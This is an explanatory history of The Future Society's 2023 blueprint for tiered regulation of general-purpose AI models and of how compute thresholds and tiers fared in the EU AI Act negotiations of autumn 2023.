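# The Future Society's 2023 proposal for tiered regulation of general-purpose AI

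## What gap in the draft AI Act was the proposal meant to fill?

*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* is a policy blueprint for regulating general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI governance, published it on 27 September 2023, while EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The blueprint proposed three tiers of rules, with the heaviest duties on the few developers of the most capable models.

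None of the official drafts at the time graded models by capability. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models because of how the European Commission had designed the law.

### A law organised by use

The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in April 2021. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the scheme as four levels of risk. The law bans a few uses outright, places most of its obligations on "high-risk" uses, requires some transparency for a third group and leaves the rest alone. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the setting in which it is used. The high-risk list includes programs that assess asylum applications or help judges research the law, but not programs that recognise songs.

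The draft's requirements therefore depended on a system's "intended purpose", which meant the use its provider had in mind, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. (A provider is the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the EU market.) *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the phrase through the draft's articles. The intended purpose helped determine whether a system was high-risk. For high-risk systems, it also determined the level of accuracy, the kind of testing and how long the provider had to keep logs. Tests did not have to go beyond what the intended purpose required.

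This is how EU product safety law usually works, and it suits ordinary products. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard for fabric that will lie under a road and a different one for fabric that will go into a dam, so nobody needs a standard for fabric in general.

A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, including some its developer did not plan for. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, can play chess (badly) although OpenAI did not train it to, and researchers have used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The Commission could have foreseen the problem, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the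 Act. Boine and Rolnick attribute the draft's omission of such models to path dependence, because the Commission carried over the approach of its February 2020 White Paper, whose concrete examples of harm were biased reoffending scores and biased facial recognition.

The 2021 scheme does not work for general-purpose models. The developer cannot tailor data and tests to an intended purpose because such a model has too many possible purposes. A school or emergency service that then uses the model in a high-risk setting breaks the law unless it does this work itself. To do so, it would need access to the training data to check whether they represent the people it serves, enough information about the model to write the technical documentation, and in most cases the means to fine-tune the model (train it further on its own material). Boine and Rolnick thought local public bodies were unlikely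 to be able to do any of this. They foresaw that users would instead ignore the law or avoid the technology.

### Two repairs

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position more than once. Under its draft of November 2021, a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any obligation, and whoever put one to a high-risk use would count as the provider. In May 2022, under a French presidency, the Council reversed this. Providers of systems that might be put to high-risk uses would now have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless they excluded such uses in their instructions. A provider could therefore avoid the requirements by adding one line to its terms of use. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was still warning negotiators about this loophole in July 2023.

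The Council's final version, Article 4b, kept the link to high-risk uses but left the details for later. The Council of the EU announced in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had specified how in an implementing act (follow-up legislation), which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. In September 2023, readers of Article 4b could therefore tell which developers might eventually have duties, but not what those duties would be.

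Member states had settled that wording in November 2022. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which by January had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Of the two lawmaking bodies, only the European Parliament had yet to adopt a position, and it used the chance. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, for a text with a new Article 28b on "foundation models". The Parliament defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Before putting one on the market, its provider would have to:

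- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remain;
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks for bias;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and assess them through extensive testing and evaluation with independent experts;
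- limit the model's use of energy and resources, and make that use measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions that allow companies building on the model to meet their own obligations;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The article applied whether the provider sold the model alone, embedded it in a product or released it under an open-source licence. Providers of models that generated text, images or other content had further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. The remaining duties were the same for all foundation models.

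Of the two fixes, Article 4b applies as a system moves towards a high-risk use, while Article 28b applies to the model before anyone has built anything with it. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, described them similarly in a note to member states dated 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It added that both seemed to respond to the same concerns.

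The Parliament and the Council each brought the version they had adopted to the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which they settle the text of an EU law with the Commission taking part. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set out what the negotiators had that September: the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's amendments and the Council's text, side by side. The country holding the Council presidency bargains for the governments but cannot concede much on its own authority. It has to ask the member states' ambassadors where they can be flexible and obtain a revised mandate, which was the purpose of Spain's November note. Both institutions then have to vote on any deal. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (2023), the talks on the AI Act began on 14 June 2023, the day of the Parliament's vote. They had been running for three months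 when the blueprint came out, and an outside proposal had its best chance if negotiators could treat it as a compromise between two texts they already had.

### The case for duties on the developer

The Future Society credits the blueprint to Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan. Moës, an economist who had worked at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, was the organisation's Director for European AI Governance and represented Belgium on international and European AI standards committees. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in early November 2023, he explained why he wanted the law to bind the companies that make the models.

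Moës counted fewer than a dozen companies offering very capable models: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and perhaps Baidu. He concluded that Europe's established firms would be building on foreign models for some time. He said the risks arise while the developer designs and trains the model, because that is when the developer determines what goes into the training data, how much bias remains and whether the model can help someone design a biological weapon. A firm that builds on the model controls none of this, and the developer can update the model after the firm has built on it. If the law puts no duties on the developer, responsibility falls by default on the European firm that deploys the product. Moës called this unfair, because that firm did not cause the risk, and counterproductive, because it cannot remove the risk.

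The biological weapon example shows the gap most clearly. A law that classifies systems by intended purpose can cover a biased tool for sorting job applications, because sorting applications is the tool's intended purpose. But it has no obvious place for a danger that comes from what a model can do when someone uses it for a purpose no provider would include in the instructions.

Moës overstated one step. Downstream firms do have some control, since fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, and Boine and Rolnick expected that most users would need to fine-tune to comply. They also noted that performance and safety depend on context, so a developer's test results for one task may be of little use in judging another. Duties on the developer therefore can't simply replace duties on the deployer. Moës's argument does support dividing responsibility according to what each party is able to do,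 which others had asked for before him. A May 2022 paper by the Future of Life Institute, excerpted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), called for the creators of general-purpose systems to share responsibility with EU companies. That October, a group of civil society organisations asked the Parliament in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) for obligations on providers that would apply before a system reaches the market. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) counts ten signatories and quotes their reasoning that responsibility should follow control, resources and capabilities, and that the providers were few and very well resourced.

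Moës's contribution was to address the case to European businesses, which might otherwise have heard only that more regulation was coming. The Future Society returned to this in *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), arguing that strict rules for a few very large models would give smaller firms legal clarity when they use those models.

In 2022, The Future Society began drafting a code of conduct for the industry and held workshops with technical staff at large technology companies. Moës recalled that some of the staff were privately alarmed by what they were building. The organisation also published a blueprint for an EU AI Office, a central body that could examine models independently, because Moës thought that leaving companies to assess their own safety was "like asking students to grade their own homework". The Future Society presented its 2023 proposal, which covers both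 obligations and enforcement, as a compilation of two years of this research.

### One rule for every model

The Future Society agreed with the Parliament about who should carry the duties. The problem with Article 28b was that it did not distinguish between models by size or capability. Boine and Rolnick's examples of foundation models include both GPT-4 and BERT, a 2018 Google language model that runs on a laptop, and both would have faced the same seven duties.

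If the drafters write those duties with GPT-4 in mind, a university group or a start-up with a small model must also pay for outside experts, extensive testing and a quality management system. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a December 2023 memo, estimated the cost of Article 28b, which it called the most "heavy-handed" option under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), the extra work would cost roughly €820,000, or 1.34% of an investment of about €61 million. For a model trained with a hundred times as many operations, it would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of nearly €2 billion. The share falls because the costs hardly grow with the size of the model. For instance, the memo put documentation and quality management at €360,000 for a model of any size.

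The Future Society concluded that the burden was negligible for large models and that the law could safely require more. These are an advocate's rough estimates, though it chose cautious assumptions such as San Francisco salaries. But labour makes up about two-thirds of the investment at 10^24 FLOP, and the memo set it at half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, so the burden would be proportionally larger for a laboratory that spends less on staff. The estimates also go no lower than 10^24 FLOP, well above the size of most models. For a project with a budget of €1 million, the flat €360,000 cost alone would take up more than a third.

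If the drafters softened the duties enough for small projects to meet them, the strongest models would be regulated lightly too, and the wording of Article 28b left room for this. Boine and Rolnick observed that nobody yet knew how to make a general-purpose model predictable, so "appropriate levels" could be read as whatever the industry could already achieve. They also worried about self-assessment. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of possible catastrophe within years, while Meta disputed that such risks existed. If providers report their own risks, a company that reports fewer gets to market sooner.

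Tiers would write different requirements for different models into the law itself. Under the Parliament's text, a regulator could perhaps interpret "appropriate" as requiring more of GPT-4 than of BERT. But standards committees and enforcers would make that distinction only after the law had passed, so a small developer could not know beforehand how much would be required of it.

Tiers also suited the state of the negotiations. In an October 2023 non-paper (an informal position paper), Google (2023) described the "tiered approach" as an idea for aligning the positions of the Council and the Parliament. Under this approach, the Parliament could keep binding duties on models, and governments that feared for their own start-ups could tell them that the heaviest duties were meant for other companies.

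## How did the proposal sort models, and what did it ask of each tier?

This outline follows The Future Society's eight-point summary of the blueprint. The summary opens with seven distinct challenges raised by general-purpose and generative AI, ranging from generalisation to misuse and the concentration of power. The Commission's first draft could not handle generalisation, which leaves a model without a single intended purpose. Misuse and concentration of power call for other remedies. A developer can make a model harder to misuse, but testing cannot change the fact that a handful of firms own the technology everyone else builds on.

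Most definitions used in 2023 conflated "generative AI", "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI". The Future Society thought that proportionate rules required lawmakers to separate models from products. GPT-4, for example, is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, while ChatGPT is a generative AI system, a product built on such a model. OpenAI makes both, but hundreds of companies make only products. If the law uses one word for both, a five-person firm that sells a writing assistant built on GPT-4 may inherit duties that the drafters wrote with OpenAI in mind.

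The boundary between a model and a system is blurry in practice. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) count the source code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the model, and everything else, such as the user interface, as the system. They add that there is no common distinction, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still treats the boundary as unresolved.

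### Three tiers

With models and products apart, the blueprint has two tiers for models and one for products.

| Tier | Providers in September 2023 | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Type-II GPAI models (cutting-edge) | about 10 | the full list |
| Type-I GPAI models (below the cutting edge) | about 14, including 6 that also make Type-II models | a subset of the list |
| Generative AI systems | more than 400 | a smaller subset |

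Of the 18 model developers, four made only Type-II models, eight made only Type-I models, and six made both. For every model developer, more than twenty companies sold generative AI systems, and this ratio underlies the blueprint's political appeal.

The proposal sets requirements for each model, so a company with a cutting-edge model and a weaker one would have to meet the full list only for the first. The Parliament's Article 28b, by contrast, treated all models alike. Unlike an exemption for small companies, the proposal would give no relief to a small company that trained a cutting-edge model.

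The Future Society justified the tiers by saying that Type-II models pose "different and more severe" challenges than the tiers below, and that Type-I models do so compared with generative AI systems. The design fits "more severe" better than "different", because the lower tiers have no requirements of their own, only shorter versions of the Type-II list. Some duties, such as labelling machine-made images, make more sense for a product than for a bare model, but a strictly nested scheme has to include them on the Type-II list as well.

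The blueprint's executive summary lists the requirements for each tier. The blueprint also proposes measures on enforcement, open-source models, combinations of several GPAI models, and the value chain (the companies between a model's developer and its final users).

### Why training compute?

The Future Society wanted to sort models into tiers by the generality of their capabilities, which in its view predicts "quite well" how risky a model is. Generality has no agreed unit, so the blueprint approximates it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

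One of the two ways developers can calculate compute is from the number of chips they use, how fast the chips run and for how long. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training at the time, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which Heim and Koessler convert into about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the final Act, would take about 4,400 chips running for twelve weeks. In practice it would take more chips, because they do not run at full speed.

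The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the model's number of parameters (its adjustable numerical values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The two methods rarely give exactly the same estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable for a threshold set at a power of ten.

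The Future Society gave practical reasons for choosing this number. Developers already have it and can predict it, because compute is one of the largest costs of a project and they have to budget for it. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that the model will cross a given threshold. This matters if Moës is right that the risks arise while the developer designs and trains the model, because a measure available only after training would come too late to affect either stage. The cost of compute also partly replaces a small-business exemption, since a laboratory that cannot afford the chips will not reach the top tier, even if the law has no rule about company size.

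Heim and Koessler add a reason not in the summary, which is that compute is hard to game. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a less capable model, so the threshold has arguably still served its purpose.

### Google's objection

A few weeks after the blueprint appeared, Google circulated a non-paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google preferred no new tier, with rules for general-purpose AI only where someone deploys it in a high-risk application. If the negotiators insisted on a tier, Google wanted them to base it on evaluated performance rather than on compute, training data or the number of users.

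The proposal argued that compute can't measure risk, partly by comparing two hypothetical models trained with the same number of FLOP. One developer checks the data for bias and errors, tests the model continuously and keeps evaluating it after release. The other does none of this, and its model is much less safe.

That is true, but it is a weak argument against using compute to decide who has duties, because the duties are meant to make the second developer behave like the first. If careful testing took a model out of the tier, the regulator would have to examine every model to find out which ones it should examine. Google's comparison has the same problem. Google wrote that lawmakers should think of crash tests for cars instead of inspecting how the manufacturer built them. But regulators must decide which vehicles to crash-test before they have any results, so they can't base that decision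 on the results.

Google's argument about efficiency was stronger. Capability rises with compute only while the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers change all three constantly. Google pointed to Mistral 7B, a small model that performed surprisingly well, and to distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the output of a larger one. It also cited LoRA, which is a poor example because it reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning, not for the original training. A threshold could therefore miss a small but dangerous model.

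The alternative also had problems, which Google partly conceded. Performance evaluations were "not commonly established or defined", and any capability test written into the Act would already have been out of date. Google proposed leaving the choice of tests, and therefore of which models the tier covered, to voluntary codes that the industry would help write. Google was also likely to be among the ten or so Type-II providers. Its technical points could still be right, but in October 2023 nobody had yet worked out how to produce a better number than the crude one every developer already had.

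Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models, instead proposed two tiers in which a model's impact on society would trigger the heavier duties. Impact is closer to what people care about than the amount of computation is. But Google's objection to counting users also applies to impact, which is known only after release.

The blueprint anticipated some of this, since The Future Society offered compute only as an approximation, to be updated until better metrics became available. But it did not limit the role of compute. A model's tier determines all of its requirements, so a model in the wrong tier has the wrong duties throughout. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds more fully than anyone else, would use them only as a first filter. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results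 would then inform which safeguards it needs. They would allow some precautionary safeguards from the start, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

### How well has compute held up?

The link between compute and general ability has held up fairly well. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which more training compute clearly goes with better text prediction. But compute correlates only weakly with results averaged over many actual tasks, and does not reliably predict results on any one of them.

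This complicates the blueprint's second link, from generality to risk. Moës's example of a danger, a model that can help someone design a biological weapon, involves a specific ability. ESM3, which works with proteins, is a model of this sort. Its developers trained it with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the Act's threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still place it in the law's upper tier. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and would leave them partly to other laws, which is reasonable if those laws exist.

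Small models have also improved. Developers once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that went from 45% to 68% after further training on good synthetic data, which took about 2% more compute. They note that such models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. This evidence suggests that compute is still a decent guide to generality, which is what the blueprint used it for, but that it predicts particular skills poorly.

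Training compute has become harder to define. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1%. The Chinese company DeepSeek then spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the initial run, mostly to improve its reasoning. A 2025 Joint Research Centre study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameters. He and his co-authors acknowledge that they would probably not have foreseen DeepSeek's shift a year earlier.

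The choice of which compute to count can greatly change a model's total. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so a regulator who counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Compute can also overstate a model's capabilities. If a developer merges two separately trained models, their compute adds up but their capabilities do not rise in proportion, so the merged model could land in too high a tier.

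### Moving the line

The blueprint's promise to update the threshold involves a difficult choice. Compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold falls a factor of ten behind the frontier in about twenty months. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) counted eight models above 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 by the end of 2028. Someone would then have to raise the threshold or let a tier meant for a few companies cover a large part of the industry.

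But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what the top tier is for. If "cutting-edge" means the best current models, GPT-4 belonged in Type-II in 2023 and should have dropped out since. If the tier is for models above some level of danger, GPT-4 stays in and equally capable models trained with less compute join it, except where society has learned to cope with what they can do. The summary uses both ideas, "cutting-edge" and "risk potential". In September 2023 both covered much the same companies, but they no longer do.

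Erben and colleagues would focus on the frontier, using compute to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models. They would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. Even the higher threshold might soon cover too many models, since 81 models exceed it by the end of 2028 in the 2025 forecast. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep the tier small, but a developer planning a model two years ahead would have to guess the future threshold.

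Regulators also need to be able to trust the compute figures they receive. Heim and Koessler see it as an advantage of compute that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, could verify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules still rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every large run. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This might catch developers who under-report, but it would also flag those who had found a better algorithm.

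### Compute spent in use

The most serious problem, which hardly anyone was discussing in the 2023 debate, is that a count of training operations leaves out inference compute, the computing a model does when someone asks it a question. Developers have learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer at that stage. OpenAI's o1 was an early example.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of sorting models by training compute. Its example is OpenAI's deep research tool, built on the o3 model, which may outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while remaining below that threshold. But a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because returns flatten out until researchers find new ways to use the extra compute. A large training run therefore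 still matters, but two models with the same training compute may now differ widely in what they can do.

Adding inference compute to the count would complicate the law. Training compute suited a law that puts duties on developers because the developer fixes it before anyone else uses the model. Inference compute depends on who is using the model and how much they are willing to spend on an answer. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold in one company's product and above it in another's, and the law would again be classifying AI by its use.

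## What happened to the tiers in the negotiations of autumn 2023?

At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, within a week of the blueprint's publication, the Commission verbally suggested "a two-tier compromise solution" to the other negotiators. All foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and an upper tier would face further requirements such as third-party audits.

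The timing is weak evidence that the blueprint influenced the Commission, because others had already proposed much the same thing. Open Future, in *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), noted that the Commission's proposal resembled its own policy paper from July. RCG, an international science-policy organisation, defined frontier models by a compute threshold in its position paper for the trilogue. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2023) traces the idea of an exact threshold to a July 2023 research paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example.

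### Spain's three tiers

Spain turned the suggestion into a paper for the member states' ambassadors, which the Council of the EU dated 17 October, a week before the next trilogue. It divided the duties among three groups:

- Providers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, and give downstream companies information and a chance to test it themselves.
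- Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also let outside experts attack the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), run a system for assessing and reducing risks, and submit to independent compliance checks.
- Providers of general-purpose systems used "at scale", meaning by 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users, would have the same red-teaming and risk-assessment duties.

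Spain proposed almost the heaviest duties for popular products, whereas the blueprint gave products the lightest. Spain's top tier was for "very capable" models, defined as those beyond the current state of the art, and Spain wanted a threshold that matched the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. The blueprint's top tier, Type-II, would have covered about ten companies from the start.

Under Spain's plan, compute above a threshold created only a presumption that a model was very capable. The provider could try to show that it was not, and a new AI Office could place a model in the tier even if it fell below the threshold.

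Google asked the negotiators to drop the "at scale" tier. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, it argued that a system with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivial tasks. It also complained that the tiers overlapped. Spain had partly acknowledged this by asking in its paper for "further consideration" of how risk duties on a product would fit with the same duties on the model inside it.

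European developers were less hostile to tiers at this stage than they later appeared. On 24 October, the German company Aleph Alpha and two other developers signed the European AI Forum's statement *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), declaring themselves "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach". They rejected compute as the dividing line and proposed openness instead. Developers who published their model and its risk documentation would have no further duties, while those who kept theirs closed would face external red-teaming and audits.

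At the trilogue that evening, the negotiators seemed to agree on the principle of tiers. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, the Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike. But Gulf News reported that the negotiators' understanding was preliminary and not yet in writing.

After Spain circulated a draft on 5 November, the debate shifted to who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament thought the decision was important enough to be made in the Act itself. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), Spain proposed two days later that the Commission alone should enforce some of the new duties.

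### The November breakdown

On Friday 10 November the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate from the member states, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Taylor Wessing dates the setback to 9 November. France and Germany had asked Spain to withdraw the tiered approach, arguing that it would hurt home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said that as he left the room he would have put the chances of success at "maybe 0% or 10%".

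Italy joined France and Germany, and on 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Every developer would publish a model card describing what the model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could set up sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

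Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory without any sanction. The question is fair, but Bareis went too far in claiming that the plan involved no external check. The three governments wanted a public body that could check the model cards and would publish suspected violations.

They argued mainly that risk lies in how AI is used, not in the technology. The Commission had reasoned the same way in 2021, and the argument still has difficulty accounting for a model that can help someone design a weapon.

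On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise text that kept two tiers but softened the duties. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", asked all providers for model cards, and added monitoring duties for models that posed a "systemic risk", initially measured by computing power. Taylor Wessing noted that the text relied on non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. The compromise offered the three governments much of what they wanted, except the single tier. The negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

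By then many people outside the institutions were defending tiers. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed two open letters. One letter, sent to the German government on 28 November, made much the same case as Moës for duties on the developer, and added that self-regulation would not be enough because a single unsafe model could endanger the public. Marcus quoted the other letter at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. It estimated that rules for high-impact models would cover "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world". Its supporters set up a website, tieredapproach.eu, to explain the compromise. The Future Society assumed a tiered approach in its December cost memo and linked to both this site and its own blueprint.

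### Could European developers afford the rules?

Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared that strict rules would put them at a serious disadvantage. American companies already had more chips, money, data and staff, and compliance would slow European firms down just as they were starting to catch up. Aleph Alpha had recently secured a funding commitment of $500 million.

Tiers partly address this objection. According to The Future Society, six companies had trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP by December 2023: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was European. With a threshold at that level or higher, Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have had only the basic duties, at least until they trained much larger models.

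But they intended to train larger models, so the upper tier still mattered to them. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported tiers, accepted that rules for the top tier could also affect start-ups challenging the biggest companies. It suggested letting small companies and research non-profits that released advanced open-source models apply for a waiver from some obligations.

The choice also affected far more European companies as customers than as developers. Bareis argued that self-regulation would move the costs of compliance and liability to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use the models. Stanford CRFM's survey of the positions recorded a split between business groups. DigitalEurope, an industry association whose members include model developers, opposed two tiers, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller companies, wanted requirements on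 foundation models.

The Future Society's memo on Article 28b addressed the claim about cost directly. It treated its estimates as an upper bound and counted only work that the article would add. The cost for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has three parts:

- Internal evaluation would cost €362,500. This pays for five extra staff for three months, two of them researchers on the highest salary that The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement.
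- External evaluation would cost €101,162. This covers ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, fixed fees, staff to support the evaluators, and a one-in-ten chance of having to repeat the exercise.
- Documentation and quality management make up the remaining €360,000, a figure based on the Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

They add up to €823,662, which is 1.34% of the investment once that includes the compliance cost itself.

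That share depends heavily on the €41.4 million in labour costs that The Future Society derived from OpenAI's accounts and used for models of every size. A laboratory with a tenth of those labour costs would invest about €24 million in the same model, and compliance would cost about 3.4% of that. The share might be lower for a European laboratory, since San Francisco salaries are, by the memo's estimate, two to three times European ones. Halving the internal evaluators' pay would reduce it to about 2.7%.

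The memo also counts the full price of the chips toward a single model, although a developer can reuse them. If the smaller laboratory spread the cost of its hardware over three models, compliance would cost about 7% of the investment in each, or somewhat less if the models shared a quality management system. That is a real expense, but a company that can train such a model should be able to afford it.

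Delay may matter more than money. The European AI Forum had complained that the rules would slow companies' entry to the market, and the memo doesn't estimate what that would cost. It allows three months for the internal evaluation of a 10^24 model and more than five for a 10^26 model. It also assumes that nine in ten models at 10^26 would fail their first external evaluation. The budget includes a second evaluation, but not the work of fixing the model beforehand or the sales lost during the delay. Developers could shorten the wait by doing some of the testing during training.

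The memo also estimates the cost of the Parliament's duties rather than the blueprint's own list of Type-II duties, and it does not estimate the cost of the stricter requirements that The Future Society recommended on the basis of the memo. Stanford CRFM was more cautious about its own proposal. It judged most of the disclosures in its lower tier to be of "minimal cost", but would not confidently estimate the cost of the upper tier. It also asked developers who complained about compliance to name the items that were too expensive.

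### Choosing the exponent

Spain's next attempt, the Presidency text of 28 November, turned the tiers into draft articles. In the version that the Council of the EU sent to the ambassadors, a general-purpose model could enter the upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", in three ways:

- It had "high-impact capabilities", which the text presumed if training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP.
- It had a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the text presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.
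- The AI Office decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

A provider whose model met either of the first two conditions had two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider could argue that its model "exceptionally" posed no systemic risk, and the Commission would decide whether to accept the argument. The Commission could also update both thresholds through implementing acts, without amending the law.

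The separate tier for popular products was gone, as Google wanted, but Spain had kept the figure of 10,000 business users and applied it to models. The article on the top tier no longer required external red-teaming. Providers would have to help draw up codes of practice, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. They could use an approved code of practice to show that they complied. Spain told the ambassadors that the text contained "only very limited obligations".

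The compute threshold did not fit the definition it was meant to apply. The text defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In November 2023 that plainly included GPT-4. But The Future Society estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. Its count of models from private companies shows how much depended on the exponent:

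| Threshold | Models above it | Their providers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | none |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 | OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, Inflection |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 | Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI |

According to the memo, the compute thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model. Even 10^24 would have covered only six companies, fewer than the ten or so in the blueprint's top tier. In a footnote, The Future Society listed "unreasonably high thresholds" among the proposals it considered too weak.

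The rule on business users could have covered GPT-4 anyway. But it could also have covered a modestly capable European model that sold well, made by the kind of company France and Germany wanted to protect. Such a model would not have met the text's own definition of a model with systemic risk, which required high-impact capabilities.

When the ambassadors discussed the text on 1 December, France still wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other governments were somewhat more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act*. A revised draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted openly licensed models from most of the duties if their weights and architecture were public. The exemption did not cover the top tier's duties.

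The final trilogue began that day, and by early on 7 December the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI. They kept the tiers and lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The number of business users became one of several criteria the AI Office could consider when deciding on individual models. By The Future Society's count, the lower threshold brought in GPT-4 and perhaps one other model, but still no European model. Rules on law enforcement delayed the rest of the talks, and the Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December.

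## How far does the final AI Act match the proposal?

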